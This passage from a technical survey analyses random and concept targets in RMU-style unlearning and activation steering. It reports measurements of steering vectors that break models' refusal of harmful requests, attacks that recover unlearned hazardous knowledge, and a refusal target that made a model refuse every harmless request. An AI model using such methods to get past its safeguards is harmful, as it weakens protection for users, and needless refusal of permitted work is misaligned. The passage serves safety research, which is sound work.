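where $v$ has length one, is perpendicular to $\hat{1}$ and changes from draw to draw. Three quarters of the target's squared length is the same every time. Changing the seed moves the target by about $0.71c$, half as far as it would move under an isotropic rule. If a researcher repeats RMU with five seeds and gets five similar models, this says little about what a target in a really different direction would do.

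None of these researchers tested how the sampling rule affects side behavior, so the effects described here are inferred from the rule. To a first approximation, a behavior changes by $c\,g^{\top}u$, where $g$ now contains the behavior's slopes, as in the earlier discussion of symmetry. Under an isotropic rule, this change averages zero. Under RMU's rule, it averages $0.87\,c\,g^{\top}\hat{1}$, and the part that varies between draws is half as large as under an isotropic rule. RMU could therefore shift some behavior consistently, with little variation between draws, and repeated runs would make the shift look like a property of unlearning in general.

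The proposition about near-orthogonality doesn't rule this out, since it assumes the vector is drawn uniformly from the sphere. Suppose a concept vector has a cosine of 0.1 with $\hat{1}$. Every RMU target then has a cosine of about 0.087 with that concept, always with the same sign. Fewer than one in a million isotropic vectors would overlap with it that much. If the concept vector's entries instead average to zero, the shared part of the target is orthogonal to it. If a model's coordinates have no special meaning, $\hat{1}$ is like one random direction, and everyone who runs RMU has been using nearly the same draw.

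Whether the shared part reaches the rest of the model depends on how the model normalizes its activations. LayerNorm, the older method, first subtracts the average of the entries from each entry:

$$x - \bar{x}\,(1,\dots,1) = x - \hat{1}\hat{1}^{\top}x$$

Subtracting the mean removes exactly the component along $\hat{1}$. The later layers would receive only $\tfrac{c}{2}v$, a target half as long, and two draws would again be nearly orthogonal. RMSNorm keeps the shared component because it doesn't subtract the mean. It divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned number.

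Zephyr, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and Llama 3 use RMSNorm, but Phi-1.5, which *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* uses alongside Zephyr-7B, has LayerNorm. Zephyr-7B and Phi-1.5 would in effect receive different kinds of target even with the same sampling rule and the same $c$.

### Replacing the random target with a concept

Dang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a target's direction can affect behavior. They tested a close relative of RMU that they call Representational Addition. It moves each forget activation to $h_0 + c\,w$, where $h_0$ is the original activation and $w$ is a unit vector. RMU would instead replace the original activation altogether.

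To find a concept vector, they collected two sets of contrasting prompts, such as questions paired with true and false answers, and trained a simple classifier to distinguish the activations from each set. The classifier's weights, scaled to length one, became $w$. They then ran the same training with a random vector as a control. Most experiments used layer 7 and a coefficient between 14 and 24.

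All figures in this table are percentages:

| Behavior | Model | Unmodified | Random target | Concept target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on TruthfulQA (one correct option) | Zephyr-7B | 39.0 | 38.4 | 44.9 |
| | Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 28.6 | 34.1 |
| Negative sentences labeled positive | Zephyr-7B | 13.3 | 16.8 | 44.9 |
| | Mistral-7B | 3.7 | 5.6 | 32.5 |
| Harmless requests refused | Zephyr-7B | 8.6 | 9.6 | 37.5 |
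| Continuations containing Spanish | Zephyr-7B | 22 | 23 | 67 |
| Continuations containing Vietnamese | Zephyr-7B | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| Stereotyped word chosen | Zephyr-7B | 52.7 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| | Mistral-7B | 60.8 | 46.8 | 36.6 |

The concept targets also produced forgetting, with WMDP accuracy in these runs ending between 25.0% and 28.2%, close to chance. The WMDP score therefore did not reflect the changes in the table.

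These changes appeared on prompts that had nothing to do with biology or hacking, although training pushed only activations on hazardous text toward the vector. The retain term should have prevented this, but it protects activations on Wikipedia articles, which look quite different from a sentiment question or a request for help. A random target could affect ordinary prompts in the same way.

The effect also occurs in RMU itself, though it seems weaker. With a truthfulness vector as RMU's target, Zephyr's TruthfulQA score rose by 0.5 points, compared with 5.9 for Representational Addition. Mistral's score rose by 3.0 points with RMU and 5.9 with Representational Addition.

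The truthfulness results are noisier than they appear in the table. TruthfulQA also has a version in which the model writes its own answers, and software scores their overlap with true and false reference answers. Dang and colleagues computed several truthfulness vectors from different amounts of data. Three came from classifiers with accuracies between 70% and 72%, yet they changed BLEU, one of the overlap scores, by +2.5, −5.3 and +7.9 points. The language and refusal effects are much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

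### Random controls that were not neutral

Most of the random controls barely changed, which supports the view that a random target carries no particular concept. The largest exceptions are on Mistral-7B.

In the stereotype test, the model fills a gap in a sentence with a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped or an unrelated word. Unmodified Mistral chose the stereotyped word 60.8% of the time and the anti-stereotyped word 31.4% of the time. After unlearning with a random target, it chose them 46.8% and 46.3% of the time. The vector built to reduce stereotypes lowered the stereotyped share to 36.6%, so more than half of its apparent effect also occurred with a random vector. The almost even split suggests that the random target erased the model's preference between the two plausible words rather than making it fairer, though the model still avoided the unrelated word.

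The other large exception is the Mistral model mentioned earlier, which gave invalid answers to 93.2% of positive sentences. With the sentiment vector as the target, only 1.2% of answers were invalid, which rules out a general problem with unlearning Mistral at this strength.

Other scores help a little in distinguishing a mean effect from an unlucky draw. Dang and colleagues list a coefficient of 16 for this test and 17 for the matching test on negative sentences, where a random target caused almost no invalid answers. The prompts are the same apart from the sentence to classify. The random-target model scored 51.3% on MMLU in this test and 55.9% in the negative-sentence test. In the stereotype test, which also has a listed coefficient of 16, it scored 56.8%. If the controls used the coefficients listed for their tests, the runs for this test and the stereotype test had the same settings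 but scored 5.5 points apart. Sampling error is only around 0.4 points, since MMLU has about 14,000 test questions. The failure therefore looks more like an unlucky run than a mean effect, although the cause could be the vector, the order of the training examples or something else that differed.

Smaller changes went in both directions. A random target raised the rate at which Mistral produced an antonym without being told to from 1.2% to 14.6%, and lowered the rate at which Zephyr named a country's capital from 24.6% to 11.2%. In a separate experiment on forgetting the text of books, a random target raised ROUGE-L, another overlap score on TruthfulQA, from 27.0 to 37.3. The truthfulness vector raised it to 38.0, so the random target produced nearly all of the same gain on this measure.

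Dang and colleagues repeated the truthfulness experiment five times on both Zephyr and Mistral and plotted the mean and standard deviation, but they do not state whether they drew a new random vector each time. They give only one result per condition for sentiment, refusal, stereotypes and language, so these controls can show that a particular random target changed a behavior, but not how often random targets do so.

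Dang and colleagues tested whether models with random targets refused too many harmless requests, but not whether they still refused harmful ones. The closest result comes from their second method, Representational Ablation. Using a random vector in that method lowered Zephyr's refusal rate on harmful requests from 90.3% to 82.7% and left Llama-3-8B's at 98.1%.

### Fixed and redrawn targets

Redrawing the random vector at every training step prevented forgetting. In Dang and colleagues' experiments on Zephyr-7B, a fixed random target lowered WMDP accuracy from 54.4% to 26.5%, while redrawn targets lowered it only to 53.1%. They attribute the failure to conflicting updates that undo one another.

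The squared error in the loss makes this precise. If $u$ changes at every step, the average loss for an activation $h$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h-(h_0+c\,u)\|^2 = \big\|h-(h_0+c\,\mathbb{E}[u])\big\|^2 + c^2\big(1-\|\mathbb{E}[u]\|^2\big)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $h$, so the loss is smallest at $h = h_0 + c\,\mathbb{E}[u]$, the average of all the targets. For isotropic vectors, $\mathbb{E}[u]$ is zero, so the minimum is the original activation $h_0$. The measured activations fit this well, since their cosine with the original activations was 0.98 after training with redrawn targets and 0.11 after training with a fixed one.

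Dang and colleagues may not have sampled their vectors by RMU's rule. Under that rule the average of $u$ is about $0.87\,\hat{1}$, so redrawing the vector would still push activations in one constant direction, at 87% of full strength. If the vector is at a right angle to the original activation, a cosine of 0.11 means that the fixed target moved the activation by about nine times its own length. By this rough calculation, a push 87% as long would leave a cosine of about 0.13. The observed 0.98 corresponds to a push of only a fifth of the activation's length.

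Their random vectors therefore probably had entries averaging zero. Their proposition about the unit sphere assumes this, although they describe RMU's own vector as having entries between 0 and 1. Noisy updates might have slowed training, but under RMU's rule the constant part of each target is longer than the part that varies, so noise alone doesn't explain well why the activations hardly moved.

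If this is right, the random controls in the table show the effect of isotropic targets but don't directly test the targets that RMU uses. The paper includes runs of RMU itself with a random target, but evaluates their side behavior only on TruthfulQA, where the score moved from 39.0% to 37.4% on Zephyr and from 28.2% to 29.8% on Mistral.

The failure of redrawn targets may not carry over to RMU either. If the target's entries are between 0 and 1, redrawing it should train the model toward $0.87\,c\,\hat{1}$ and might well produce forgetting. If the targets are isotropic vectors, RMU's loss would be smallest at an activation of zero, because RMU doesn't add the target to the original activation. Both outcomes differ from the unchanged model that Dang and colleagues observed.

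### An ablation that enlarges what it should remove

Representational Ablation is supposed to remove a concept from activations on the forget text. The target is

$$h_0 - c\,(w^{\top}h_0)\,w$$

If $p = w^{\top}h_0$ is the activation's component along the concept vector, the target's component is $(1-c)\,p$. A coefficient of $c = 1$ removes the component, but Dang and colleagues mostly used coefficients between 40 and 120. At $c = 50$, the target's component is $-49p$, so training reverses the component and makes it 49 times as large.

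Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmful requests fell from 98.1% to 1.9% after "ablation" of the refusal vector with a coefficient of 60. Training had pushed the model hard along the refusal axis, in a direction that depended on the text, because an activation with a negative component receives a positive one. The drop therefore doesn't show that the model had lost its representation of refusal. That conclusion may still be correct, because Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal component exactly and their models also complied.

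The random controls are affected too. Dang and colleagues expect ablation along a random vector to fail at unlearning because it removes something unrelated to any concept. With large coefficients, the length of the push probably matters more. By the earlier estimate, the push in Zephyr-7B is about $c/64$ activation lengths. Arranged by the coefficient listed for each test, the random controls on Zephyr show a steady trend:

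| Test the control comes from | $c$ | Push, in activation lengths | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | | | 54.4 | 58.4 |
| Refusal | 40 | 0.6 | 52.1 | 57.6 |
| Truthfulness | 50 | 0.8 | 50.2 | 57.7 |
| Language | 68 | 1.1 | 47.9 | 58.1 |
| Stereotypes | 90 | 1.4 | 43.8 | 56.8 |
| Sentiment | 120 | 1.9 | 37.7 | 53.8 |

Forgetting increases with the coefficient at every step, which fits the original claim that longer activations cause forgetting. At layer 30, with a coefficient of 3,200, random ablation reduced WMDP accuracy to 25.7%, but it also cut MMLU accuracy to 30.9% and left the model unable to write sensible answers.

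This kind of damage can look like an improvement. In the books experiment, random ablation at a coefficient of 450 removed nearly all the knowledge the model should have kept, yet the model's score on a TruthfulQA test with several correct options rose from 34.3% to 52.2%, higher than with any concept vector. The most likely explanation is that the model could no longer tell true answers from false ones and spread its probability across both, which scores better than preferring common misconceptions.

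### The case for choosing a target

Some researchers have returned to meaningful targets. According to Dang and colleagues, LUNAR (2025) objects that random targets make models incoherent, which is a problem where people need to rely on the answers. LUNAR uses reference prompts, such as questions about things that don't exist, and moves activations on the forget text toward the region where the model normally can't answer. The model should then respond to a hazardous question as it would to a question about an invented person. ReVa (2026) keeps RMU but replaces the random vector with a refusal vector to make the unlearned model more honest.

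Dang and colleagues found some support for the claim about coherence by having a larger language model compare pairs of answers for grammar and meaning. Models trained with concept targets often wrote better answers to WMDP questions than models trained with random targets. They did worse on MMLU questions, possibly because the concept vectors overlap with features the model needs for ordinary subjects.

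A meaningful target can also affect behavior too broadly. With Representational Addition and a refusal target, Llama-3-8B declined every harmless request in the test. This doesn't show that ReVa has the same problem, but anyone using a refusal target should check for it.

Defenders of random targets can reply that unlearning doesn't require a target that represents a concept. A random vector requires no contrasting prompts or classifier, and nobody has to decide which concept to put into the model. On Zephyr-7B, WMDP accuracy fell to 25.6% with a random target and 28.2% with a truthfulness vector. On Mistral-7B, it fell to 25.5% with the random target and 25.0% with the truthfulness vector.

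The reply holds for those models at layer 7, but not for every model and layer. On Qwen2.5-7B, a random target lowered WMDP accuracy only from 64.4% to 58.8%, while a vector for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 42.6%. The reasoning vector also reduced general knowledge more, lowering MMLU accuracy from 71.8% to 62.8%, compared with 69.0% for the random target. At layer 30 of Zephyr, WMDP accuracy was 47.9% with the random target and 32.0% with the truthfulness vector.

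Designers who choose a target have the advantage of knowing which side effects to look for. Someone who trains a model toward refusal will think to test it on harmless requests. A random target doesn't suggest what to test, so it is easy to miss an unexpected change in how the model handles stereotypes or sentiment labels.

### How much the model forgets

Unlearning with either kind of target seems to hide knowledge more than erase it. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* argues that RMU works largely by flooding the residual stream with junk when the model processes hazardous text. The knowledge can remain in the parameters even though the later layers can't use it.

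An undergraduate thesis on the blog duahaulaplanh supports this with an experiment on Gemma-2-2B. Most of RMU's effect depended on a single "junk direction", and removing it restored 74.2% of the accuracy lost on WMDP's biology questions and 65.8% on its cybersecurity questions. The thesis also concludes that the model constructs this direction from features it learned in pretraining about the topic it is meant to forget, so the direction isn't random. This fits the two parts of the loss, since a model has to recognize hazardous text to scramble it. The experiment covers only one small model, but it suggests that the model's own features help determine the final direction, along with the researcher's random draw.

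Dang and colleagues accept that their methods may only mask knowledge. They tried five ways of recovering it from Zephyr-7B, whose original accuracy on the biology questions was 63.9%. Unlearning had reduced this to between 26% and 30%, depending on the target. Under the most effective attack, accuracy returned to 62.8% with a random or truthfulness target, 63.8% with a sentiment target and 62.5% with a refusal target.

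The target did matter under one of the other attacks, which raised accuracy to 59.0% with the random target but left it at 25.3% with the truthfulness target. That attack also cut the truthfulness model's MMLU score from 54.9% to 47.4%, so the 25.3% may partly reflect damage to the model. One run per target is too few to conclude that concept targets resist recovery better.

Recovered accuracy also doesn't always prove that the knowledge was still there. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, point out that some tests put substantial new information into the model, so it might be relearning the material. This objection is weaker against the Gemma result, because removing a direction from a model's activations doesn't teach it any biology.

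## Random directions added while a model runs

In unlearning, testing each random target requires a training run, so researchers rarely test more than a few. Steering needs no training, so a researcher can add a random vector to a finished model's activations, record the answers, and then try another vector on the same model. As a result, there is much more evidence on random directions for steering than for unlearning, at least for one side behavior, harmful compliance.

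*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,000 random vectors per model. The unmodified models refused all 100 harmful requests in the test, but they answered some of these requests when random vectors were added.

### Strength relative to the activations

The intervention is one addition at one layer:

$$x_i^{(l)} \leftarrow x_i^{(l)} + \alpha v, \qquad \alpha = c\,\mu^{(l)}$$

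Here $v$ has length one, $\mu^{(l)}$ is the average length of the activations at layer $l$, and $c$ is the coefficient. Korznikov and colleagues drew the entries of $v$ from a normal distribution and then rescaled the vector, so every direction was equally likely, unlike with RMU's targets. They added it to every token of the prompt and the answer, except special tokens such as the one that marks the start of a turn.

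The factor $\mu^{(l)}$ adjusts for the length of activations, which varies greatly between models and layers. A vector of length 10 would overwhelm an activation of length 5 but barely change one of length 500. With $c=1$, the added vector is as long as the average activation, whatever the model. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to the activation, so $c$ determines how far the activation turns: about 27 degrees for $c=0.5$, 37 degrees for $c=0.75$ and 63 degrees for $c=2$.

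The same relative strength has different effects in different models. Average compliance on a single harmful request peaked at 4% with $c=1$ in Falcon3-7B and reached 8% with $c=2$ in Llama3-8B. Very strong steering lowered the rate again, because the answers stopped making sense and nonsense counts as safe under the grading rules. Llama3-8B was most vulnerable to steering around layer 15, near the middle, and much less vulnerable in its late layers.

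### The main result and its revision

In the February 2026 revision of the paper, random vectors led Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests in 4.6% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 3.8%, averaged over 1,000 vectors and 100 requests. Llama lost less than 1% of its general knowledge at the chosen strength, so the vectors had not broadly damaged the model.

Another language model, Qwen3-8B, judged whether each answer was harmful. People checked 100 of the Llama answers it had flagged, one for each request, and agreed that 94 were harmful. Correcting for these false alarms would lower Llama's rate to about 4.3%. The check didn't cover harmful answers that the judge missed, because it was meant to establish a lower bound.

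The abstract of the first version, from September 2025, gave a range of 2–27% for random vectors. The revision gives 1–13%. The settings of the main experiments changed in between:

| Version | Model | Layer | $c$ | Average harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Llama3-8B | one third of the way through | 2.0 | 17% |
| September 2025 | Qwen2.5-7B | one third of the way through | 1.5 | 10% |
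| February 2026 | Llama-3.1-8B | middle | 0.75 | 4.6% |
| February 2026 | Qwen2.5-7B | middle | 0.5 | 3.8% |

Weaker steering is the most likely reason for the drop. The Llama comparison also involves a newer model, but both versions use the same Qwen2.5-7B model, judge model and set of requests. The layer changed too, but if Qwen resembles Llama3-8B, moving to a middle layer should have raised compliance. The old upper figure of 27% also matches Llama3-8B's rate on malware and hacking, its worst category of requests, rather than any model's average.

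The rate at which random steering breaks refusal therefore varies with the model, layer and coefficient, and the 4.6% applies to only one combination of them. The weakness does not appear to be limited to small models, since random vectors produced a rate of roughly 25% on Llama3-70B in the first version.

### Random vectors and benign features

Korznikov and colleagues also steered with directions that have a known meaning. They took these from the company Goodfire's sparse autoencoder for layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction, or feature, tends to respond to a recognizable topic, which is why developers like to steer with them.

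In a test on only one harmful request, features caused 2 to 4 percentage points more harmful compliance than random vectors at the same layer and coefficient. The experiments with all 100 requests can't confirm this gap because they used different layers for features and random vectors. In the first version, features averaged 11% compliance at two thirds of the depth, below the 17% for random vectors at one third of the depth, on a slightly different Llama model. These results suggest that a harmless meaning doesn't make a vector safer than a random one.

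Some of the most harmful features had ordinary labels, such as "brand identity" and "physical positioning". Steering Llama-3.1-8B with the brand identity feature, using the default settings of Goodfire's public interface, also led it to answer harmful requests. Sometimes the model gave a disclaimer before complying, and a test that only checks for refusal phrases could count such an answer as a refusal.

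No feature made the model comply with every request. The most effective one in the first version worked on 49 of the 100 requests, and the most effective one listed in the revision worked on 35. When a feature worked on one request, its chance of working on a request from another category was often barely above that category's usual rate. Transfer was poor even within a category. Random vectors showed the same pattern on Llama and Qwen.

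### What the draws have in common

The averages of 4.6% and 3.8% estimate the mean effect of random steering. It has an effect on average even though the sampling rule is symmetric, partly because the measured rate can't go below zero, so draws that strengthen refusal can't offset those that weaken it.

Measuring the draw effect requires more care, because vectors with the same underlying risk will break different numbers of requests by chance. If each of 1,000 features had an independent 11% chance of breaking each request, about 99% of them would break at least five. The first version's experiment had the same 11% average, but only 66.8% of its features broke at least five requests, while the worst broke 49. Chance alone can't explain such a wide spread, so some features are more dangerous than others.

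The evidence is weaker for random vectors. If all vectors were equally risky, an average of 4.6% on Llama would mean that about 49% of them broke at least five requests. Only 38.7% did, which suggests that the harm is concentrated in a smaller group of vectors. On Qwen, the expected share is 33% and the actual share is 31.3%. That result is consistent with equally risky vectors, although a count at a single threshold could miss real differences.

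The draw matters much more for individual requests than for a benchmark score, which may barely change. The models always output the most probable next token, so a given vector and request produced the same answer every time, and whether a model refused a particular request depended on the vector drawn. Many of these differences cancel out over 100 requests, and two vectors can have the same number of failures but on different requests.

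Weak transfer also makes screening difficult. A vector with a 4.6% chance of breaking each request has a 39% chance of breaking none of the 20 requests in a test, and even then it has a 61% chance of breaking at least one of the next 20.

### Benign steering that weakens refusal

Developers rarely deploy a random vector on purpose and are more likely to steer a model toward something useful. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two such cases in *Steering Externalities*, using Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B.

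Their first vector made models more likely to help. They built it from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer. In Gemma, it reduced refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%. It also raised harmful compliance in Llama-3-8B from 2% to 38.5% on 400 direct requests. This large increase is unsurprising, since a vector built to suppress refusal will probably suppress it on harmful requests too.

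The second vector made models write in JSON, a data format that programs can read. Xiong and colleagues averaged the difference between activations on prompts with and without an instruction to use JSON, and scaled the result to a unit vector $u$. They then chose the strength separately for each activation $h$:

$$c = \bar z - h^{\top}u$$

where $\bar z$ is the average component along $u$ when the prompt does ask for JSON. The push thus goes only as far as the written instruction would normally take the model. On Llama-2, valid JSON rose from 61% to 74% of answers, and harmful compliance rose from 0% to 11.5%. The comparison is with the unsteered model, so it doesn't show how much of this a random vector of the same length would have caused.

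Xiong and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of steered and unsteered models and found the largest differences at the start of the answer, especially on harmful requests. Refusals usually begin with an apology or a statement that the model can't help. If steering replaces that opening with a curly bracket, the model tends to continue the data structure. A brief disturbance at the start can therefore change the entire answer, which may be why steered models stop refusing but keep their general knowledge.

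They also propose that steering makes harmful prompts look harmless to the model. Their evidence is a two-dimensional t-SNE map of layer 30 activations, on which 60.8% of harmful prompts crossed to the harmless side under compliance steering and 58.2% under JSON steering. But t-SNE doesn't reliably preserve distances, and the two shares are nearly equal even though compliance steering did more harm.

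### Does the refusal direction explain it?

Korznikov and colleagues found that their 30 most harmful features had an average cosine similarity of 0.027 with the refusal direction, not much above the 0.016 typical of a random vector in 4,096 dimensions. The seven cosines they list individually lie between −0.022 and 0.024. They conclude that the harm comes from more complex interference with the model's nonlinear parts, rather than from vectors that happen to point away from refusal. They did not measure the random vectors' similarity to the refusal direction.

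Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found the opposite pattern. They studied vectors for nine traits, such as sycophancy and openness, in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Each vector was the average difference between activations on two versions of a prompt that differed only in the answer letter at the end. For each vector, they measured its cosine with the refusal direction and its effect on harmful compliance, defined as

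$$\text{slope} = \frac{A(1.5) - A(-1.5)}{3}$$

where $A(m)$ is the percentage of harmful requests that the model answers when the vector has coefficient $m$. On prompts that told the model how to begin its answer, the correlation between cosine and slope was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. The more a vector pointed toward refusal, the more it protected the model. The exception was the smallest model, Qwen 3B, with a correlation of 0.15, but even there the correlation was −0.82 on plain requests. Each of these figures rests on only nine vectors.

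Yet the overlap itself did not cause most of the effect. When Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from the vectors, the average change in harmful compliance typically shrank by only 15 to 25%. This can happen if the measured refusal direction $\hat r$ is an imperfect stand-in for the direction that matters, $h$. Suppose their cosine is $\rho$, and each steering vector $v$ overlaps with $\hat r$ only through its component along $h$. Removing $\hat r$ then leaves

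$$h^{\top}(v - \hat r\hat r^{\top}v) = (1-\rho^2)\,h^{\top}v$$

The overlap with $\hat r$ would predict the harm perfectly, but removing that overlap would reduce the harm by only the fraction $\rho^2$. A 20% reduction corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.45, which is within the range Joad and colleagues found between refusal directions from different sets of prompts.

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (August 2026), Li and Kasneci looked for a direction whose removal from a given steering vector would restore refusal. They started from a random unit vector and trained it for this purpose. Two constraints limited how far the training could weaken the intended effect of steering or increase refusals of harmless requests. They then rescaled the edited steering vector to its original length.

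The results below are averages over three traits and seven kinds of prompt, most of them designed to get around refusal:

| Harmful compliance (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

The intended effects mostly remained, averaging 88 to 113% of their original size depending on the model. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, removing two, four or eight directions balanced safety and usefulness no better than removing one.

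The learned direction varies between vectors, and those for the three traits had cosines between 0.24 and 0.84. Li and Kasneci averaged the three directions and removed the average from a sycophancy vector not used in training. This reduced the increase in harmful compliance from 10.6 to 4.7 points, while removing a direction learned for the sycophancy vector itself brought compliance below the unsteered level. The traits therefore share part of the harmful component, but part of it is specific to each vector.

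All three findings can be correct. The trait vectors come from contrasts between ways an assistant might answer, so it isn't surprising that they vary along directions related to refusal, and that this variation predicts their harm. The features studied by Korznikov and colleagues barely overlap with the measured refusal direction, so overlap can't explain much about them. They could still have a harmful component in another direction, as the trait vectors did. The August result shows that such a component can be found and removed for trait vectors, but not that every vector has one. Li and Kasneci did not test random vectors.

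### Damage or direction

A skeptic could argue that the direction hardly matters. At $c=0.75$, the added vector is three quarters as long as the activation, which is a large disturbance, and refusal may be the first behavior to fail. This could happen because later layers rescale the activation, which would shrink the existing refusal component to about 80% of its size whichever random vector was added.

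The small loss of general knowledge is only a partial answer to the skeptic. Choosing among four options may be harder to disrupt than deciding whether to refuse, so a damaged model could still keep its score.

Reversing the vector is a better test. Damage caused by sheer size should be the same whether one adds or subtracts the vector, while an effect of its direction should change sign. Half the difference between the two results gives the part that reverses, and half their sum gives the part that doesn't. Li and Kasneci ran both versions. With a coefficient of 1.5 and prompts that forbid the usual phrases of refusal, harmful compliance changed by the following numbers of percentage points, averaged over the three traits:

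| Model | Vector added | Vector subtracted | Part that reverses | Part that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +27.3 | −17.0 | 22 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +33.0 | −8.9 | 21 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +36.7 | +13.2 | 12 | 25 |

In the Qwen models, the effect depends mainly on the sign of the added direction. In Llama, both signs weakened refusal. The floor at zero can hide an improvement in a model that already refuses nearly everything, but it can't make an improvement appear as a 13-point increase. The slope used by Li and colleagues subtracts one sign's result from the other's, so it would miss damage common to both signs. Their strong correlations therefore don't rule out such damage.

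Size alone still can't explain the Llama result. The edited vectors were as long as the originals, but adding them at the same coefficient raised compliance by only 1.9 points, and subtracting them lowered it by 3.0. Most of the harm depended on a particular component, even though steering in either direction along it was harmful.

The learned direction might instead work by adding some refusal to the vector, which would compensate for the harm without removing its cause, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The training did reward extra refusal, and compliance in the Qwen models fell below the unsteered level. But subtracting a vector with added refusal should make the model less safe, and in Qwen2.5-7B the edited vectors increased safety both when added and when subtracted.

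Random vectors transfer weakly between requests, which is the best evidence that they do more than damage the model. If only the size of the disturbance mattered, vectors of equal length would break the same fragile requests, but different vectors broke different ones. Steering vectors for languages also varied widely in their effect on Llama-3.1-8B, with harmful compliance of 12.4% for Russian and 0.9% for Arabic. Direction evidently matters, but nobody could have predicted how from the vector's meaning.

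Random vectors could still weaken refusal for every request, with the direction affecting which requests the model then complies with. Adding and subtracting the same vectors at several strengths would help separate these two effects. Under the second-order approximation, the part of the change that reverses when the vector is subtracted should grow in proportion to the coefficient, and the part that doesn't reverse should grow with its square, at least while both are small and the compliance rate is not already 0%. Measuring the probability of a refusal's first words, as well as whether the model complied, would detect changes even when the compliance rate stays at 0%.

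## Noise added in training and testing

A random steering vector stays the same for every token and every prompt, so its effects accumulate in one direction. Noise usually changes, and many training methods draw a new random vector at every step, so most of the effect cancels out over thousands of steps. The remaining effect depends on how strong the noise is, where it enters the model and how it is spread across directions.

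### What remains after averaging

The second-order approximation used earlier for behavior also applies to the training loss. If $L(h)$ is the loss for an activation $h$ and $\xi$ is the noise added to it,

$$L(h+\xi) \approx L(h) + g^{\top}\xi + \tfrac12\,\xi^{\top}H\xi$$

where $g$ is the slope of the loss and $H$ its matrix of second derivatives. If a researcher draws $\xi$ once and keeps it, both terms stay, and for a short vector the slope term is usually the larger. Now suppose the noise changes at every step, and its entries are independent with mean zero and variance $s^2$. The slope term averages to zero. The average of $\xi_i\xi_j$ is $s^2$ when $i=j$ and zero otherwise, so only the diagonal of $H$ contributes:

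$$\mathbb{E}[L(h+\xi)] \approx L(h) + \frac{s^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

Training on the noisy loss therefore penalizes curvature. Among solutions that fit the data equally well, it favors flat ones, where a small disturbance hardly changes the loss. The same derivation applies to noise in a model's parameters, with $H$ taken with respect to the parameters.

The penalty applies only to the directions that contain noise. If the noise has covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the extra term is $\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma H)$.

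*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* applies this expansion to RMU and concludes that pushing activations toward a random vector raises the loss on the text to be forgotten. But RMU keeps one vector throughout training, and its entries don't average to zero, so the slope term remains. At best, the argument applies to an average over many models, each trained with a different vector.

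### Two clues

The shape of the noise can determine which behavior a model learns. Suppose a model scores how harmful a request is as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is a clue from the request's topic and $x_2$ is a clue from its wording. In the training data, both clues always equal the correct score, so any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly.

Add independent noise to the clues, with mean zero and variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$. For weights that add up to 1, the expected squared error is exactly

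$$w_1^2s_1^2 + w_2^2s_2^2, \qquad \text{smallest at } w_1 = \frac{s_2^2}{s_1^2+s_2^2}$$

With equal noise on both clues, the model gives each a weight of 0.5. If the noise has three times the standard deviation on the wording as on the topic, the weights become 0.9 for topic and 0.1 for wording. The two models agree on all the training data. But on a request with a dangerous topic and innocent wording ($x_1=1$, $x_2=0$), the first gives a score of 0.5 and the second 0.9. If both models refuse requests that score above 0.7, the first complies and the second refuses.

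Equal noise isn't neutral here either. If the network stored the wording clue in numbers a third as large, the same noise would disturb it three times as much, and the result would be the second model.

### Noise on input embeddings

*NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) added noise to embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, during supervised fine-tuning. The method draws each entry of the noise uniformly between −1 and 1 and multiplies it by $\alpha/\sqrt{Ld}$, where $L$ is the number of tokens, $d$ the number of entries per token and $\alpha$ a coefficient. The noise over the whole text then has a magnitude of about $\alpha/\sqrt3$ regardless of text length, so each token in a 400-token example gets half as much noise as each token in a 100-token one. The scaling rule comes from adversarial training, where researchers compute a damaging disturbance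 instead of drawing one at random.

The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, and had GPT-4 compare the model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Adding noise during fine-tuning raised the model's win rate from 29.8% to 64.7%. Its answers also became almost three times as long, although those in Alpaca averaged only 270 characters.

The table gives results for three training sets, with ChatGPT as the judge. Each cell has the percentage of comparisons won, then the average answer length in characters:

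| Noise | Alpaca | Evol-Instruct | OpenPlatypus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 / 375 | 62.6 / 864 | 57.2 / 1,101 |
| Uniform, $\alpha=5$ | 62.6 / 1,062 | 67.6 / 1,404 | 61.0 / 1,428 |
| Uniform, $\alpha=10$ | 61.2 / 1,010 | 65.6 / 1,697 | 60.6 / 1,834 |
| Uniform, $\alpha=15$ | 61.9 / 820 | 66.6 / 1,651 | 61.7 / 1,694 |
| Gaussian, $\alpha=5$ | 60.9 / 1,371 | 65.1 / 2,066 | 59.1 / 2,061 |

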